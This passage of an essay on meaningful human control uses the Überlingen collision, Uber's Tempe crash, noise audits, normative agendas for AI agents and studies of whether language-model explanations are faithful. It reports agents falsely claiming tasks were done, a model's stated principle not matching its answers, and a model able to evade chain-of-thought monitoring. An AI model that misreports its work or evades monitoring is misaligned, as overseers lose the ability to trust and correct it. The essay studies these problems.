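- The navigator said that the other aircraft was going to pass beneath them. If so, this was a reason not to go down.
- The command "climb, climb" depended on the other crew's receiving the opposite command, but the words themselves gave only a direction. The cockpit display showed differences in height and whether they were changing, but the BFU considered it small and easy to overlook.
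- The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" as soon as the radio frequency was free. By then the controller had turned to another screen to help an Airbus land at Friedrichshafen, and he did not hear them. None of the Tupolev's crew reacted to the report either.

The copilot, who was probably right about what to do, had no official function on this flight. He repeated the TCAS command when it grew more urgent, but the instructor had already decided. He was in much the same position as the taxi's remote worker, who may see a child in the road but cannot apply the brakes.

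The controller had already failed to recognise the conflict in time. At least 103 seconds before the collision, he needed to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend to keep the aircraft properly separated, but he did so 60 seconds too late. He was doing several jobs at two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians were working on the system that night, so his screen could not show its usual visual alert, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The telephone system had also failed, and he had tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and rang Zurich three times in the last 48 seconds, but he did not answer. An audible alert also sounded in the control room, but nobody noticed it. By then the controller already knew of the conflict.

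Following either the controller or TCAS could have kept the aircraft apart. They collided at 34,890 feet, about 1,100 feet below their original height, so the Tupolev would have passed well beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. A team from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found in simulations that the aircraft would also have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS commands accurately. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS.

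Aviation therefore needed a rule about which instruction pilots should follow, but its existing rules conflicted. The Tupolev's flight manual described looking out of the window and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS command. Pilots were to avoid such manoeuvres under one international document but could use their best judgment under another. The BFU concluded that the regulations were incomplete and "partially contradictory", and listed this among the systemic causes of the accident. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Eurocontrol holds that TCAS commands take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

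The instructor's decision was a single error, if it was an error at all given what he had read. The BFU could not determine why he made it. He may have had high expectations of controllers or reservations about TCAS, or he may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite command. One decision with several possible explanations is weak evidence of what he would have done on another night.

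The instructions provide better evidence of a broken pattern. They left unsettled a whole kind of case, in which a controller and TCAS give opposite orders, whether or not such a case ever arose. The training had the same gap. The Tupolev's pilots had never practised with TCAS in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had, but their exercises did not include a TCAS command that conflicted with a controller's instruction.

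The controller's lateness was also part of a wider problem. For years, managers had tolerated leaving one controller on duty during quiet hours. In May 2001, the same controller recognised a conflict but misjudged the separation he needed, and no second controller was there to check him. Both incidents lacked the same safeguard, and it is easy to see how that would lead to more failures of this kind, although two incidents do not establish a pattern.

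TCAS also failed to reverse its commands when both aircraft descended. It could reverse a command if a crew went the wrong way, but the version on these aircraft first required the difference in height to exceed 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft descended at almost the same rate and were still less than 100 feet apart in height eight seconds before the collision. The designers had a good reason for the condition, because crews would stop trusting a device that kept reversing its commands. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and Eurocontrol found that with it TCAS would have issued a reversal, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed.

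### A changing label in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. Uber had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the system's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go. Every classification after the first came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

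| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
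| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

All this time the woman was simply walking across the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. "Other" meant an unknown object.

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a "goal", meaning what objects with that label usually do. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of travelling along it. But whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded before the change. So after each new label, it usually predicted that the woman would stay where she was. Once a label had lasted long enough for the software to record a few new positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car. Both predictions were wrong, and both implied that the car could safely carry on.

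When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it was worried about false alarms. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when it began. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

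Brakes were not the problem a little earlier. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and limited the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. At 44.6 mph, or 19.9 m/s, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. In that time the car covers about 25.6 metres and slows to 15 m/s. It then needs another

15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres

to stop, which makes about 42 metres in all. The speeds that the NTSB lists put the car roughly 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the collision. Ignoring any delay in processing, the car could still have stopped within Uber's own limits. It needed only to recognise that she was crossing.

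The NTSB found that the operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been attentive. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected the woman, and kept looking there for 5 seconds. The pause in braking in effect left it to the operator to respond, but she did not know this. The NTSB gave her distraction by her mobile phone as the probable cause. It also held that Uber had done too little to guard against people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works.

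The table shows that until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the software's labels led it to predict that the woman would enter the car's path, so it had not recognised the danger earlier and then lost track of it. The unstable label was harmful because the software discarded her earlier positions when the label changed. If it had kept them, alternating between "vehicle" and "bicycle" would have had much less effect. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history even when its label changed.

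A stable label would not have been enough either. When the software classified her as a bicycle twice in a row, it still predicted that she would travel along the lane. To predict that she would cross outside a crosswalk, it needed to keep detecting her and classifying her as a pedestrian. Even then, the NTSB notes only that it might have made that prediction.

The investigators found the rule that produced the failure, and it applied to every object, so this crash is stronger evidence of a pattern than a single crash would ordinarily be. The software's ability to detect that a person was walking into the road depended partly on whether its label for her stayed the same, which has nothing to do with the danger to her. Someone pushing a bicycle in the dark would be especially at risk if her outline resembled two or three types of object at once. The data from a single trip cannot show how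 often this happened in other encounters.

### Like cases, different treatment

Tempe also provides a documented case of similar situations being treated differently because of the software's design. Suppose two women are crossing the same road at the same speed, one at a pedestrian crossing and the other fifty metres further on, and a car is approaching each of them from the same distance. The reasons to slow down are equally strong, because hitting either woman would be equally bad.

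The software assigned goals only to pedestrians near a crossing. To predict that any other pedestrian would cross, it had to rely on her observed movement, and it could do so only if it kept recognising her as a pedestrian. The NTSB writes that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A pedestrian's distance from a crossing is relevant to how likely she is to step out, but once she is halfway across the road, it has no bearing on the reason to slow down.

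This was a standing feature of the software, so it concerns what the system would do as well as what it did. It also looks more like a blind spot than an erratic pattern, because the weaker treatment applied to one identifiable group of people.

The braking rules also treated emergencies unevenly. After the one-second pause, the software applied the maximum permitted braking if that could still prevent a collision. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. So the car braked more gently for a person who stepped out a little too close than for one who stepped out slightly further away. The NTSB found that this increased the risk of testing on public roads, and Uber later changed it.

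The uneven braking may not be a failure of receptivity, even though it looks like a broken order. The software registered an emergency in both cases and differed only in what it did next. Fischer and Ravizza require a pattern in the recognition of reasons, not in the response to them. One could also say that the software never treated a less severe injury as a reason to brake hard, and so could not recognise a whole kind of reason. It is hard to choose between these descriptions for software, because the same line of code both identifies the reason and determines the response.

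The two crews above Überlingen are another example. The Boeing operator's manual prohibited crews from manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS command, and contained nothing like the Tupolev manual's emphasis on the controller. If a controller had told the Boeing to climb just as TCAS told it to descend, its crew might well have obeyed TCAS, whereas the Tupolev's crew, in an equivalent position, obeyed the controller. This is not certain, because the Boeing's manuals also left the final decision to the pilot in command. If it is right, the response to a conflict between TCAS and a controller depended on which airline's aircraft was involved.

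### Measuring inconsistency across many cases

An organisation can find out how much professionals' judgments differ by giving them all the same cases. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a noise audit. Each person judges every case independently, and the organisation measures how widely the judgments of each case spread around their average. It doesn't need to know the right answers.

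Unwanted variation in judgments, or noise, has three sources. Level noise occurs because some people are stricter on average than others. Pattern noise occurs because people differ about particular cases, even after allowing for their average strictness. Occasion noise occurs because the same person judges the same case differently at different times, for instance when she is tired.

Suppose the council audits two small teams of surveyors by asking them to rate the damp in two flats on a scale from 0 to 10. The damp is slightly worse in flat 2.

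| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Team A: Dev | 4 | 5 |
| Team A: Ella | 6 | 7 |
| Team B: Farah | 4 | 7 |
| Team B: Gus | 6 | 5 |

In both teams, the two surveyors differ by two points on each flat. Every rating is therefore one point from the average for that flat, and each team has a total noise of 1, measured as a standard deviation. With the same surveyors rating every flat, the total divides as follows:

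total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In team A, Ella always rates two points higher than Dev, so all the noise is level noise and the equation is 1 = 1 + 0. In team B, each surveyor's ratings average 5.5, so there is no level noise and the equation is 1 = 0 + 1.

The difference matters for regular receptivity. Suppose the council repairs any flat with a rating of 6 or more. Dev would approve neither flat, Ella would approve both, and Farah would approve only flat 2, which has the worse damp. All three respect the order of severity. But Gus would violate it by approving flat 1 and rejecting flat 2. The two teams would still get the same score in an audit that reported only total noise.

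Level noise is a difference in thresholds, so it can produce a gap if the council gives Ella the mild cases and Dev the severe ones.

Pattern noise is less predictable. If the council randomly assigns flats to Farah and Gus, each flat has an even chance of a repair, because Farah's judgments offset Gus's. But if Farah leaves and someone like Gus replaces her, the council will always repair flat 1 and never flat 2. The system's pattern will be worse, even though the measured noise will fall to zero because the two surveyors will always agree.

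The table cannot show occasion noise, because each surveyor rated each flat only once. Perhaps Gus gave flat 2 a low rating because he saw it at the end of a long day. To find out, the council would have to show him the same photographs some weeks later, preferably among so many others that he did not remember them. If his ratings reversed, his first ratings would be weaker evidence of which reasons he can recognise, and stronger evidence of when he can recognise them.

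The operator in Tempe shows how much a person's receptivity can vary within minutes. She looked down towards the console 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash, and seven of these glances lasted at least 3 seconds. She spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the console while the car was moving on public roads. A test of her eyesight or her knowledge of road safety would not have revealed this. Her training and experience were adequate, and she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

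One can audit an AI model's moral judgments with the same method. Suppose a company asks a language model whether a taxi should stop for a school bus, then asks again with a different street name or the options in a different order. These details make no moral difference, so a different answer would be inconsistent. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the company should also repeat the original question unchanged, or it might mistake occasion noise for sensitivity to the street's name.

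But a model could get a perfect score on this test by always answering "stop". To detect that, the company must also change something that matters, for example by asking about the burning school bus, which the taxi should drive past. A model that still answered "stop" would be consistent but wrong. Testing for receptivity therefore requires both pairs of cases in which the answer should stay the same and pairs in which it should change.

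Even a good score doesn't show whether the failures follow a pattern, as with the fog-blind and erratic taxis. A company would learn more from a list of the mismatches than from their number.

### From recorded cases to possible ones

Regular receptivity covers cases that never arise, so no count of actual cases can establish it directly. Statistics can help with some of these cases. Suppose a tester draws 300 pairs of cases at random and finds no inconsistency. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the tester has fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. But this evidence applies only to cases like those in the collection the pairs came from. If that collection includes no burning buses, drawing more pairs from it would provide no evidence about them.

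Uber's large number of test trips is weak evidence of how well its software responded to people crossing away from a pedestrian crossing. By the time of the crash, its test vehicles had travelled the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. The NTSB also lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving vehicles in automated mode across all of Uber's test sites. Another vehicle struck the test vehicle in 33 of them, and the test vehicle did not hit a pedestrian in any. But a trip tested the software's response only if someone crossed that way in front of the car, and the total number of trips does not show how often that happened.

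A lapse can be a failure of receptivity even if it causes no harm. About 23.5 minutes before the crash, the operator drove along the same section of road and looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. Nobody was crossing, so nothing happened. If someone had been, the operator would have been no better placed to notice than she was on the next lap. Investigators examined the earlier lapse only because of the crash.

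A consistency score covers many cases without explaining any of them. Accident reports usually concern one failure, investigated because it was a failure, so they are a poor guide to how often a system succeeds. But investigators can examine how the system works. Once they know that the software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, they can work out what it would have done in many cases that never occurred.

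Investigators can use simulations to test some of these cases, but they have to keep the relevant mechanism the same. Eurocontrol's finding about the first TCAS commands meets this condition for the devices, because their software was unchanged and only the crews' responses varied. Its finding about a reversal depends on modified software, so it shows that engineers could have given TCAS a capacity to recognise this danger and implies that the version on the two aircraft lacked it.

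Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash also concern a different mechanism. The car came with its own collision-warning and emergency-braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no way to prioritize one system if both sent commands. The engineers avoided a conflict like the one at Überlingen by disabling one of the systems.

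Volvo modelled 20 variations in the woman's speed and angle as she crossed. With no response from the operator, its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the speed of impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. These results assume perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walks in a straight line at a constant speed. They suggest how well Volvo's system might have recognised her, but it was disconnected, so it did not make the mechanism driving the car more receptive to reasons. Similarly, a remote worker whom the taxi never consults does not make the taxi more receptive.

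The same limit applies to a claim Uber made after the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own account of how the new software would have handled a crash in which it was not used. Even if the account is accurate, it describes the receptivity of the new software, not that of the software that failed to recognize her that night.

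## Whether a third party can understand the system's pattern

Investigators traced the braking of Uber's car in Tempe to a few rules, but knowing the rules does not make the resulting pattern more sensible. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a sane outsider who interviews the agent, knows its values and beliefs, and asks whether the reasons it recognises and misses fit together for someone with that outlook. A system may have no single outlook. The driverless taxi, for example, depends on engineers, managers and a remote worker, who may disagree, and on a classifier that may not value anything.

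### Explaining a gap and making sense of it

The council with damp flats repairs those ranked from 3 to 5 and from 8 to 10, but not those ranked 6 or 7. An outsider who visits its offices can soon learn that a staffing rule sends every case ranked 6 or higher to a surveyor who approves repairs only in the worst cases. She can then predict what the council will do about any flat in the borough, but she still can't say what reason it could have for not repairing a flat ranked 7 when it repairs flats ranked 5.

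The staffing rule explains the gap much as a loose wire explains a flickering lamp. To make sense of the gap as a response to reasons, the outsider would need to find something the council believes or cares about that makes damp at 7 seem a weaker reason for a repair than damp at 5. A false belief that the council's insurer automatically repaired flats ranked at 6 or 7, but no others, would be enough, just as a false belief about refunds made sense of the ticket buyer's pattern. But nobody at the council believes anything like this.

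The staffing rule is arguably itself a response to reasons, since the council wanted a person to look at serious cases because mistakes about them do the most harm. But a good reason for adopting a rule need not be a reason for everything that follows from it. The council adopted this rule to take severe damp more seriously, and as a result it takes some severe damp less seriously than mild damp. Once the outsider learns the rule's purpose, she should find the pattern harder to understand.

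A shortage of staff can sometimes make an omission understandable. If the council had too few people to read every report properly, anyone could understand why it overlooked the mildest damp, since sensible people who can't deal with everything deal with the worst first. But the shortage wouldn't make it understandable to overlook damp rated 7 while attending to damp rated 3.

The third-party test requires an account of the council's decisions that makes sense as a set of concerns and also gets the cases right. An outsider can predict the decisions from only three numbers (the model's threshold, the surveyor's threshold and the hand-off point), but those numbers don't make sense as a set of concerns. "The council cares about its tenants' health" is easy to understand, but it wrongly predicts repairs at 6 and 7.

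### Whose values and beliefs

Suppose the surveyor thinks damp below 8 dries out once the heating comes on, while the engineers who built the model think damp of 3 or more can harm a baby's lungs. The outsider could judge the council's pattern by either view.

| Damp | What the council does | By the engineers' outlook | By the surveyor's outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | No repair | Makes sense | Makes sense |
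| 3 to 5 | Repair | Makes sense | A waste of money |
| 6 and 7 | No repair | Makes no sense | Makes sense |
| 8 to 10 | Repair | Makes sense | Makes sense |

Neither outlook makes sense of the whole pattern, and the outsider has to judge all the cases by one standard. She could understand every decision by using the engineers' outlook below 6 and the surveyor's from 6 up. But if she may change outlooks wherever the system changes components, any system with understandable components will pass, and she will never detect a gap at a hand-off. She could excuse the ticket buyer in the same way, by crediting the buyer with one set of values for prices up to $5 million and another for higher prices.

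However, people do understand some systems that apply different standards in different places. A country might let each region decide how much damp a landlord may leave untreated. A visitor who finds that landlords must treat damp at 5 on one side of a river but not on the other understands this once she learns that the regions govern themselves. Self-government is a reason both to divide the decisions among the regions and to accept different answers. The council has no such reason for wanting its surveyor and its model to disagree.

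A single standard might be found in reasons further back from the decision. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) discusses a scale on which Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio arrange the reasons behind a system's behaviour. Proximal reasons are close to the action, while distal reasons are further back and usually broader. For example, a car steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway. She intends to leave because she is going home, and she is going home because she wants to sleep early and do her job well tomorrow. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a car can respond perfectly to every proximal reason to slow down, merge or give way, and still fail to respond to the driver's distal plan of getting home safely rather than quickly.

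The people who operate a system tend to supply its proximal reasons, while designers, managers and lawmakers tend to supply its distal ones. The taxi's remote worker wants to answer correctly whether a vehicle is a school bus. This proximal reason explains what she does, but it doesn't apply to the brakes. The distal reason, that children should cross the road unharmed, applies to the sensors, the model, the worker and the brakes, so an outsider can use it to assess the whole taxi.

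Distal reasons are too general to settle specific choices. A concern for children's safety, for example, does not determine how cautious a taxi should be when it detects a ball rolling into the road. A company also has several distal reasons, so the outsider can cite safety if the taxi stops and the passenger's wish to arrive on time if it drives on. Unless she knows how the company ranks these concerns, she can make almost any pattern look understandable.

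### Actual reasons and reasons people act on

Veluwenkamp thinks Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale leaves a more basic question open, because it lists intentions, plans and goals, which strictly speaking are not reasons. He distinguishes normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of doing something, from motivating reasons, which lead a person to do it and, on the account he uses, consist of a belief and a desire. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Both kinds of reason occur at every distance from the action, since someone can be wrong about her career as well as about the next junction.

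According to Veluwenkamp, a system under meaningful human control has to track normative reasons. He draws his argument from the theories of individual responsibility behind the idea of tracking. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on beliefs and desires like everyone else. She lacks control because she can't respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping, so a theory based only on motivating reasons couldn't explain her lack of control.

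This seems right about tracking, but the third-party test needs both normative and motivating reasons, as the case of the woman who feared mobile-phone masts showed. Normative reasons determine which cases the outsider should examine, and motivating reasons help her see how the recognised cases form a pattern.

Veluwenkamp then raises a difficulty about whose reasons a system tracks. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, imply that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, which means that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else in the same circumstances. If they are correct, no set of normative reasons belongs to the operator rather than the designer. We then can't find out who is responsible for a system by asking whose reasons it tracks. He sees three ways out:

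- Deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would rule out some widely held moral theories.
- Let tracking concern motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, and find new grounds for thinking that tracking matters to responsibility.
- Stop using tracking to assign responsibility, and leave that job to tracing.

He finds the last the most plausible. The difficulty matters less for the third-party test, because the outsider isn't trying to work out who is responsible. If the operator and the designer have the same normative reasons, she needs only one list of cases. But they may still hold different beliefs and values, so she has to choose whose to use when she interprets the misses.

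### A policy stated in advance

She could instead use a policy that someone wrote down before the system began to act. Baum and colleagues propose this for AI agents, software that plans and carries out many steps with little supervision. The person who delegates work to the agent, whom they call the principal, sets out a normative agenda. It specifies the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle what to do, and when it must hand a decision back to the principal. The agent's behaviour must change when the agenda changes. The principal later compares what the agent did with the agenda, and revises the agenda if necessary.

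Their main example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a decent reason, such as a scheduling conflict or a peripheral topic. But most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice and their requests compete with older commitments to journalists and collaborators. The principal cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she wouldn't notice it from any single refusal.

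"Students ask late" explains the pattern just as the staffing rule explains the council's gap. The pattern may even reverse the order of reasons, so that students with stronger reasons for a meeting are less likely to get one. If the students with the most urgent problems ask latest, because the problems have only just come up, the agent would fit in a routine chat requested three weeks ago and turn away a student whose thesis is due on Friday.

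A normative agenda would give the outsider much of what she needs. It applies to everything the agent does and ranks concerns that would otherwise compete, and she can read it. Baum and colleagues also use it to answer Veluwenkamp's worry about whose reasons a system tracks. The reasons in the agenda are the principal's because they come from her roles. Perhaps everyone has some reason to keep unpublished work confidential, but this norm is in the principal's agenda because she belongs to a particular institution.

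Baum and colleagues treat the contents of the agenda as defaults that further facts can defeat, not as a closed list of rules. For example, the agent may normally decline an unexpected request from a journalist, but not if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. An outsider who knows that the defaults can be defeated will not count every exception as an irregularity.

However, nobody can write down everything they care about. If the research leader's agenda doesn't mention mentoring, the refusals may look perfectly orderly to an outsider who judges by the text alone. Baum and colleagues expect such omissions, and say that reading the agent's record will often show the principal a commitment she had never put into words. She can then revise the agenda. This is a sensible way to improve the agent, but the outsider must not use the revised agenda to judge what the agent did before.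 Otherwise the council could discover its gap, add a line giving low priority to damp at 6 and 7, and claim that its past decisions had made sense. The outsider should use the agenda in force at the time, together with any commitments the principal demonstrably already had.

A policy can also be clear, settled in advance and still unreasonable. The taxi company might require its vehicles to stop for children leaving a yellow school bus but not for children leaving any other vehicle. A taxi that drove past children leaving the swimming club's white minibus would be following this policy. But the colour of a bus is as irrelevant to whether children need protection as Edward's baseball cap is to whether he needs help. A policy provides coherence, but an outsider still has to check it against the reasons that actually exist.

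The hardest problem is that Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single principal, leaving aside shared oversight and principals that are institutions. The council and the taxi company are both institutions, so someone would first have to combine many people's views into one agenda. If a committee voted on the agenda line by line, it could adopt commitments that contradict each other, as in List and Pettit's dilemma.

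Even so, a policy stated in advance is the best available standard. The surveyor's outlook and the engineers' outlook each explain only part of what the council does, whereas a policy can cover all of it. The views of operators and designers are still evidence of what the policy meant.

### Accounts, logs and explanations

When the agent is a person, the outsider can ask about her reasons. Coates and Swenson describe Marcia, who has promised to collect a friend from the airport but is depressed and can't get off the couch. When her friend complains, Marcia admits she should have come and says she has been failing all her friends lately. The friend learns from this about many occasions besides the airport trip. Coates and Swenson take the remark as a sign that Marcia recognises reasons in an understandable pattern, because it shows that she would see the same reason in similar cases.

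The taxi's remote worker can describe the images she saw, and the engineers can describe the rules they wrote, but nobody can give a first-hand account of why the model labelled a school bus a delivery van.

Logs record what each component registered and when, and they don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, so they can be used to correct other accounts. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and others in which testers looked for weaknesses in AI agents on a live system. Some agents reported finishing a task when the system's state showed they had not. But a log is useful to the outsider only if she can see patterns in it. Baum and colleagues ask that it preserve enough of the agent's reasoning to relate each action to the agenda, and that a person be able to review many actions together. Correct justifications don't meet this requirement if there are too many for a person to read.

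A log also covers only cases that have occurred, whereas Marcia's remark covered cases that had not. Language models can explain their own answers in ordinary sentences, which looks like a substitute for her remark, but an explanation may sound reasonable and have little to do with what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer, and some test this by checking whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do next.

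### Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanations

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual form of the test, which has two phases. In the first phase, a predictor, who may be a person or another model, sees a question, the model's answer and an altered version of the question, then predicts how the model will answer the altered version. In the second, the predictor reads the model's explanation of its original answer and predicts again. The researchers compare both predictions with the model's actual answer to the altered question. Only the explanation is added between the phases, so any improvement should be due to it.

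In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measure the improvement as a share of what was possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 85 per cent with them, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25 per cent, which is the share of errors that the explanations removed.

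Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most cases were short profiles of people, from which the model had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. Others were moral dilemmas. Five language models predicted the tested models' answers. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with gains of between 11 and 37 per cent, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. A model's own explanation helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. They infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outside observers lack.

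But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the altered case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle that one should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

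An interviewer could easily have understood the principle that GPT-5.2 stated, which many people hold, but the model's answers were not based on it. A preference for sparing women would fit both answers, though two are too few to establish that the model has this preference.

Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that models were hiding their biases, and mostly did not find them. When models predicted a person's income, misleading explanations were more common if the altered case changed the person's education or occupation, but not if it changed their sex, race or age. They conclude that the models mainly have difficulty explaining how they use the most relevant facts. An outsider may therefore not be facing an attempt to deceive her, but the explanations she gets are least reliable about the facts that matter most to the prediction.

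That study did not use human predictors, although the third party in Fischer and Ravizza's test is a person. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both people and language models as predictors. Hong and Roth chose 50 yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and altered each in seven ways. People then predicted how a "robot", which was actually the older model GPT-4, would answer the altered questions, and were told to ignore their own view of the correct answer. Explanations made their predictions more accurate. Explanations also raised the accuracy of two language models on the same task, by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model and about 15 for the stronger one, which had less to gain because it already predicted fairly well without help. The benefit varied considerably with how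 the questions were altered, so no single figure measures how useful an explanation is.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports worse results for explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended requests. Its predictors were five models, ranging from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8. Explanations from two Qwen models helped none of them. After further training, the Qwen models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false.

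The earlier results from Mayne and colleagues came from simple cases in which a few listed facts varied and the model chose between two answers. A gap in a system's pattern is more like the unusual behaviour in the later study, because a third party wants to know why the system did something nobody expected. Explanations seem to help least in those cases.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Mayne and colleagues got similar results when they gave predictors this reasoning instead of an explanation written for users. In its model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (September 2026), OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well observers can monitor the model through its chain of thought. OpenAI also found that the model could evade this monitoring, though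 largely in tests that instructed it to do so.

A perfect score on these tests would not fully show whether an outsider can understand the system's pattern. Suppose a model that screens loan applications rejects everyone whose surname begins with K, and outputs this rule as its explanation. People who read the explanation would correctly predict the result for every such applicant. They would understand how the model works, but they would also know that its pattern makes no sense as a response to reasons for and against lending.

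### Clear accounts of the parts

Each of these studies tested explanations from a single model. In a system, every component could have an accurate explanation while the behaviour of the whole remained baffling. When the taxi drove past the swimming club's minibus, an outsider could have collected the following accounts:

- The sensor log shows that red lights were flashing.
- The model's explanation is that the vehicle had some features of a school bus but no markings, so its confidence was low.
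- The remote worker explains that someone asked her whether it was a school bus, and that it wasn't.
- The engineers explain that the braking rule applies only to school buses.

All four accounts are true and easy to follow. None of them mentions the children, because no component had the job of looking for children. The outsider has enough information to work out that the taxi would have stopped for the same children if they had been leaving a school bus. But she has to put this together herself, and the company's concern for children doesn't explain the pattern she finds.

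Small uncertainties about components also add up. Suppose good explanations let her predict each of four components correctly 95 per cent of the time. If her mistakes are independent and any one of them makes her prediction about the taxi wrong, she will be right about the taxi only about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴).

A better test would ask her to predict the whole system's behavior. It would show her a foggy morning on which the taxi stopped for a school bus, give her every component's account, and ask what the taxi would do if the fog lifted. She will probably expect it to do at least as well in clear weather. But if she understands the hand-off, she will see that the taxi may drive past the bus without consulting the worker. She can then ask whether anything in the company's policy could make sense of a taxi that protects children better in fog.

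Sometimes a whole system is easier to understand than its parts. An outsider who studied any one of the council's three damp detectors would be puzzled by its gap, but she could understand their majority vote at once. So she can't judge whether a system's pattern is understandable by examining its components one at a time, whether or not she can understand each of them.

### Feeling in control

People who use a system may feel that they understand it and that it understands them. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared this feeling with how people drove. They put 24 drivers in a simulated, partly automated car that overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. At some point in every automated trial, and without any warning, the car followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened.

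In half of these trials, the driver and the automation steered together, each exerting force on the wheel. In the other half, the driver took over completely by turning the wheel hard enough, and the automation resumed after she let go. After each trial, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with various statements, including that they had enough control and that the vehicle understood their intentions.

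Drivers rated themselves as better understood in trials where the automation's steering conflicted less with their own. But the automation followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand, and its settings never adapted to the driver, so it did not understand them. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning can make people feel understood by a system that does not respond to their intentions. An outsider who looked at the controller would immediately see that it does not respond to them, because she would ask what the car would have done if the driver had wanted something else.

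George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted quickly to the failure to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control. Drivers both felt more in control and reacted faster when they shared the steering with the automation, which counts against the explanation that drivers who feel in control become overconfident and pay less attention. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control.

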